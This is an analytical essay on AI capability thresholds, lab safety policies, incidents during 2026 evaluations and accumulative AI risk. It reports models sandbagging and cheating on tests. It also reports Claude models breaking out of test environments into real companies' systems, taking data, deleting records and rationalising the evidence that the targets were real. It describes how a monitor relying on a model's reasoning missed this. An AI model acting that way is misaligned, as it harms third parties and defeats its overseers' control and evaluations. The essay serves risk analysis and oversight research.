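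Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They give the model tools, reword their instructions, train it on similar tasks or remove its tendency to refuse. The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but a user who tries fifty times has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one correct solution.

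Tests rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers also ask experts to grade its answers and staff to estimate how much it helps them. A careful developer then leaves a safety margin by acting at a lower score than the one it fears. The margin has to cover abilities the testers missed, improvements that users add later, and progress before the next round of tests. For example, if the margin is 12 points and new models gain one point a month, the developer has a year to prepare its safeguards, or six months if progress is twice as fast.

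### Errors in both directions

Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A model that recognises a test can cause the same error by deliberately doing badly. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the tasks in a test, and the developer's threshold is 50 percent. If the model deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could solve, it scores 45 percent and the developer judges it safe.

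METR looked for strategic underperformance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that such underperformance was unlikely. Reading the reasoning also revealed many cases of cheating, which would have made GPT-5 look more capable than it was if nobody had noticed. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. Checking a model's reasoning works only while models write their plans where testers can read them.

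People can also overestimate a model. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, a sceptic cited that work as a reason to doubt an Anthropic survey in which the median heavy user reported doubling their output. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's abilities because they favour tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures sped up after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

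Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how far their abilities exceed it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had reached this point by August 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold then depends more on expert judgement, just as the models become more capable.

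### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research and development (R&D). A model would meet it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The threshold is also met if progress across Anthropic's models becomes twice as fast as before.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for such a doubling. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Anthropic can count the threshold as met if it observes these conditions or expects them.

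Early in the year, Anthropic had weak evidence that its model was below the threshold. In February, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

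| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI has made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus warns that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
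| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress |

As Zinner points out, the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because one concerned a single model and the other the company's overall direction.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic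 risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR objected that the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than two" accurately described 1.97, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their figures. The scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1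 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration under way in October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers accelerate. This may well be true, but competitors and governments then have to trust METR's judgement about how close one company is to a threshold that matters to all of them.

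### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

Doubling the speed of progress requires much more than doubling the output of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Discovering better algorithms in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

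*rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)*.

If experimental computing power stays the same, increasing discovery two- to threefold requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new discovery takes more work than the last. Her figure is close to the average of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. However, METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

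A threshold set at a doubling of researchers' output would have been crossed much earlier. Four months before METR's assessment, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, and assuming the new code was as good as the old, he inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes output from progress, so his figure does not show that its threshold was met.

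### Was the recognition late?

Judging by benchmark scores, Anthropic's determination looks somewhat late. By METR's main estimate, the company had already made as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as it would have made in about two years at its earlier pace. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the acceleration would be smaller against a faster baseline.

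The determination looks early relative to the danger. METR did not think AI could yet autonomously make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic acted on a forecast, which the policy allows because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. If research doubles in speed and the company needs six months of new models to confirm it, the company will have made a year of progress at the old pace by then.

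A better test is whether Anthropic acted at the right level of doubt. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has met its threshold, *A* the cost of acting when it hasn't, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it has. The developer should act when

*p > A / (A + M)*.

If missing a crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 9 percent. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 leaves roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above the threshold of two, if its confidence interval captures all the uncertainty. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not would stay silent at 40 percent. Under the same ten-to-one assumption, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met in August, when it privately called a crossing plausible. Anthropic might object that false alarms are harmful, since rivals who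 hear that one lab has doubled its speed may hurry too.

Anthropic made its determination in a prospectus, where companies have strong legal reasons to warn investors about risks. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders can't judge whether it was being cautious or reporting acceleration it could already almost observe.

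Anthropic therefore seems to have recognised that it had crossed its threshold roughly on time or a few months late, but before the loss of control that the threshold is meant to warn about. This was partly luck, because METR's complaint about the February report was that nobody had properly checked for the kind of acceleration that followed.

### Biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. By September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

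His doubt is reasonable because a safety margin works only if scores rise gradually enough for a model to land inside it. If scores jump from far below the margin to far above the threshold, the developer gets no warning until the model exists, and may already be using it by then. Some apparent jumps, though, occur because outsiders see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a one-time leap when the first Mythos model appeared, whereas the unreleased ones make a lasting acceleration more plausible. If developers tested intermediate versions internally, they would see some jumps as gradual increases.

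The best experiment on AI help in a laboratory suggests that written tests can overstate the danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it. Models of the time did well on biology questions, but their users still had to handle cells and equipment.

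AI may still have helped participants in the trial. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. The models were also more than a year old by the time of the Mythos 5.2 judgement, and the participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a current model.

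In biology, Anthropic acted before any laboratory study had shown that models helped much, while in AI research its public statements lagged behind its internal data. A single misuse can do more harm in biology, which may explain some of this difference. Acting early did not guarantee safety, however. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in the classifiers meant to block chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

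### Which way forecasts have missed

Developers set their margins partly by how fast they expect models to improve, so forecasts that are too low make the margins too thin. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Skilled amateur forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

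Specialists in AI acceleration made similar errors. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the speedup was much larger than he had realised or expected. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the labs had warned of this for some time.

These misses are correlated, because one unexpected acceleration can make many forecasts wrong at once. Most also come from domains where AI has improved quickly and anyone can check the scores. The novices' laboratory results show that forecasts can be too high when people have to apply a model's knowledge by hand. In software, mathematics and AI research, it is safer to assume that a forecast is too low, and developers should set their margins on that assumption.

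### Moving the line

A company that nears its threshold can also change it. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had a threshold of two years of progress in a single year, observed or projected. The baseline was then the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, measured by the computing power behind the models and adjusted for better algorithms. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the baseline includes the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. This makes the threshold harder to meet, because the fastest pace is at least as high as the average, although the two versions measure progress differently and cannot be compared exactly.

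Anthropic also lists versions that took effect on 29 April and 26 May 2026, so it revised the policy three times in about ten weeks. The August report assessed models as of a date one week after the July version. The timing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was tidying its definitions for a decision it expected or making that decision easier to avoid.

The commitments that apply once a model crosses a threshold have weakened more clearly. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. In May 2025, about a week before it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also stopped requiring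 its security to protect against employees who already had access to systems that process model weights.

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to FutureSearch, Google listed both of its thresholds for machine-learning research as not reached by its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31 percent. Google and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so Google may not be further from danger than Anthropic.

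Some revision is unavoidable, since nobody could have written a good definition of automated research in 2023. Anthropic publishes its policy versions with the changes marked, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information it was not required to. The texts do not show any developer openly moving a threshold because a model had crossed it, but they do show developers loosening rules as they became more burdensome to follow, as one would expect under competition.

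### A limit that rivals could share

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will accept the rest of the pacing proposal only if the whole industry joins. The models of racing and pacing predict this reluctance. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety,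 but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure on 22 November. Before later training rounds teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, pretraining teaches it to predict text. If *p* is the probability the model gives to each word fragment that actually comes next, its loss and perplexity are

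*loss = average of −log p*, and *perplexity = exp(loss)*.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the loss, a measure of prediction error, of OpenAI's models on company code they had not seen. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the earlier model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments of code, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposes that labs agree on limits and not cross each one until their ability to monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

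Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed limits of this kind on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, this is a rare case of a leading developer holding back while its rivals could continue. Their essay did not name an outside body to check compliance.

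Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture any of what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards successful answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates some of his figures.

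| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan adds that labs could shift their loss figures by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path.

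A limit on loss could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight models, those with the same perplexity improved over time about 52 percent as fast as the best models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because researchers who could no longer improve pretraining would work on later stages instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a limit on computing power, because more efficient training has driven much of the recent acceleration.

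A numerical limit gives rivals something to agree on and makes some violations easier to prove. A lab's loss is also harder to dispute than whether it expects its research to double in speed. But unlike the threshold in the laboratory games, a loss of 0.76 is only a stand-in for catastrophe. A company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous, and sincerely believe it was safe because it was keeping the agreement.

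Each lab currently calculates the measure by testing its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the labs' curves but not their heights. Public text would not solve this, because labs could train on it. An outside evaluator could keep one secret set of text and run every lab's models on it. The evaluator could also test the finished models for skill at research and at evading monitoring. The labs would have to give it access to unreleased models and agree to stop when any one of the measures reached its limit.

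## Incidents recognised only afterwards

In both AI testing and cryptography, people discovered late that safeguards they relied on were weaker than they had thought. In 2026, models being tested to learn whether they were dangerous did damage by breaking into the systems of real organisations. In Anthropic's case, the testers believed the tests had no connection to the outside world. In cryptography, AI models found weaknesses that specialists had overlooked for years.

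### Four intrusions during tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of about 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems instead.

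A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company knew, and the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

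Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August, when it was gathering records for METR and found a set that its first search had missed. The incident had occurred in January.

| Model | What its written reasoning said about the target | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, same victim) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Took user data and deleted records | The victim's system stopped responding |
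| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Malicious code ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until late in the run | Entered one company's systems | The model stopped by itself |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took login details, changed settings and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |

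No human stopped any of these runs, although each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The harm stayed small partly by luck. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's code all belonged to security companies, which deliberately install new software to inspect it. The public repository where the model had published the code removed it within an hour.

The four cases exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

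### A first explanation that did not hold

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making a model behave as it should). It said the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably". In September it revised this explanation and accepted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, that judgment clearly appeared in the model's reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

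The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, but it carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays. Mythos 5 had enough evidence to notice the boundary, but it interpreted that evidence in whatever way let it finish the task.

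Later reruns weakened another reassuring point from July. Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that model from the same moment, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time.

Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One system that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's case. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Two safeguards can therefore fail together if one relies on the other's account of the situation. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

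Part of the problem may go back to a choice made during training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. Developers competing for customers will often have to weigh a weak safety warning against a clear gain in usability.

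### Other companies and the European response

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. According to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion.

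All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent failures, and refers to its earlier report of breaches at three labs that shared one vendor. Competing companies are not separate checks on each other's mistakes if they all buy tests from the same supplier.

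Since 2 August, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research. If so, it would not cover tests of unreleased models, including those during which the intrusions happened.

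Both companies had disclosed their incidents themselves. If disclosure mainly brings an investigation, the next company has less reason to search its records as thoroughly as Anthropic did. Regulators could reduce this problem by punishing companies more severely for failing to look or report than for the incident itself.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK had reached the third round after 18 months of evaluation.

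In June Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, about an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. The researcher working with the model did not specialise in this kind of cryptography.

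HAWK's security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker can recover a key of size *n* by repeatedly finding the shortest distance between points in a lattice of only

*n/2 + 1* dimensions.

For a key of size 512, that means 257 dimensions. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security. The attack reduced the expected work for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break.

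Specialists had already questioned HAWK's security. In May, NIST warned that the scheme's "relatively novel security assumptions" still needed to be better understood (Mattsson and Apon, 2026, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*). Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close (Leiden University, 2026, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*). A person reached similar results later that week, though the published attack may have shown them how.

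Ducas also admitted that the team had gone "one step too far". They had knowingly taken a risk to make HAWK as efficient as possible, and a version with safe keys would be too inefficient to compete with other schemes. In this case, competition did push skilled people past a safety limit they could not locate, although they knew it was near and had submitted their work so that others could look for it.

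Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) put the interval at about 17 hours but warned against treating this as the time needed to evaluate the attack. The designers had known about the attack since June, so the quick withdrawal doesn't show how fast they would have responded without advance notice.

A second result shows how easily testers could have underestimated the model. Anthropic asked it to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model at first made no attempt and responded that improvement was impossible. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The full cipher remains unbroken. Finding the attack took the model about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it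 before they were confident it was correct. If models keep finding attacks faster than people can check them, the delay between finding an attack and confirming it will grow.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

HAWK had never protected anyone's data, but later discoveries concerned systems that do. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks, which it protects, to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

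The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. These had "always existed" but did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They neither confirmed nor denied a request to pause, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar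 discoveries.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked the labs to pause, and adds that it is unclear whether all of them did. By his account, the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and officials feared that China might steal the work. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) quotes the NSA's statement of 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". This denial is broad and does not rule out a narrow request about one field. The administration probably did make the request, since separate news organisations reported it from their own sources, but it is still unclear whether the labs stopped.

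A pause would keep the most dangerous details from reaching more people and give operators time to replace weak systems. It would help less if rivals could find the same weaknesses on their own. Two companies did so separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too. But both are American companies at the front of the field, so their experience is weak evidence of how soon a less advanced lab would catch up.

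### Repair before a catastrophe

These cases offer grounds for optimism. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find within three days what it had missed for months, so no single company had to notice everything. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records, added live monitoring and gave METR access for an independent investigation. When its researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse in the real world.

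HAWK is the clearest success. NIST's competition exists to find weak designs before anyone depends on them, and HAWK left the competition before it could do harm. The damage from the December discoveries will take longer to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably need longer. New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied.

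### What incident reports leave out

Anthropic's wider search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is weak evidence that few remain hidden in its records. A search that missed a third of such incidents would still have found all four about 20 percent of the time. The four were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them and they all came from one supplier. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could miss a harmful act that left no such signs. If a company has not searched, its lack of reports is not evidence that it had no incidents.

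Reports also over-represent incidents that are easy to find. None of the four models tried to conceal what it had done, and their written reasoning helped Anthropic reconstruct events. A model that hid its actions would be more dangerous and less likely to appear in a report.

The delays mattered little in these cases because the harm did not grow before anyone noticed it. A harm that doubled every week would have become about 4,000 times larger in the twelve weeks it took to find the earliest of the July cases. Even a perfect record of finding slow, contained incidents would therefore be poor evidence about fast-spreading ones.

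A catastrophe might still follow smaller incidents of the same kind. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before the intrusions, though its pre-release tests had not shown how severe the behaviour could become. A mathematical weakness in encryption can emerge without such warning, since one discovery can expose many systems at once. The finders told the government this time, but an intelligence service that found the same weakness first would have good reason to use it secretly, leaving others with no incident to report.

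## Harms that add up below any single threshold

AI developers and regulators mostly judge one model or incident at a time. They could handle each one sensibly and still end in catastrophe. Many independent risks can add up, damage can accumulate until a system fails, and one kind of harm can weaken society's ability to deal with another.

### Many small risks

Suppose every new model carries a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, independent of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in 100 releases is

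*1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*.

A regulator that rejected anything riskier than 1 percent would approve all 100 models. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, it would have to limit each release to a risk of about 0.05 percent. A limit on each model's risk therefore means little without an estimate of how many models will follow.

However, the risks may not be independent. If the 0.5 percent reflects a doubt that applies to all the releases, such as whether a common training method is sound, the total risk could be as low as 0.5 percent. Developers may also learn to make releases safer. If each release is 5 percent less risky than the one before, the total risk stays below 10 percent no matter how many releases follow.

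### Lasting damage and weaker repair

Lasting damage builds up only if it arrives faster than society can repair it. If 3 units of harm arrive every year and institutions can repair 4, there is no backlog. If they can repair only 2, the backlog grows by one unit a year, and a system that fails at a backlog of 10 units will fail after ten years.

Unrepaired damage is more dangerous if it also reduces the capacity for repair. Suppose institutions can repair 4 units of damage a year, minus half a unit for every unit of unrepaired damage in the backlog. They can keep up with the usual 3 units of new damage a year until an unusually bad year leaves a backlog of more than 2 units.

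| Backlog after the bad year | One year later | Three years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

The threshold is a backlog of 2, where institutions can repair damage exactly as fast as it arrives. Beyond it, the damage grows by itself. But in the year after a crossing, the backlog rises only from 3 to 3.5, which would be easy to overlook. A failure that is already on its way but not yet visible is the result of past damage.

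The threshold also depends on how much harm arrives each year. If 3.5 units arrive instead of 3, the threshold falls to 1. A new harm that looks tolerable by itself can therefore lower the threshold for all the others.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. The decisive kind is an abrupt catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system, while in the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

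The accumulative path begins when various AI systems do limited damage in areas such as the economy, politics and the armed forces. The damage spreads between these areas, and the effects amplify one another. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and wars.

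The threshold would be the point where a modest shock is enough to cause irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where it lies and acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of the feedback involved.

The last step, from a weakened society to permanent collapse, has the least support. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies later recovered, so the pandemic supports only the claim that disruption spreads. The 2040 scenario also relies on a large trigger, an attack that blacks out much of three continents. That would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier damage contributed.

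### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better or more cheaply, governments and companies depend on people less, and votes, strikes and boycotts lose much of their force.

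Changes in one part of society make other parts worse. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on automation. If the state supports the people who lost their jobs, they become dependent on a government that has less need of them.

People might grow richer and keep the right to vote while they lose influence, so there would be no poverty or coup to alert them. The threshold would be the point after which they could no longer regain that influence, and Kulveit and colleagues list its location as an open research question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment, that people lose meaningful influence and that they lose every realistic means of restoring it. Researchers could look for signs of the first condition, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Nobody could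 confirm the second at the moment of crossing, because it is a claim about the future.

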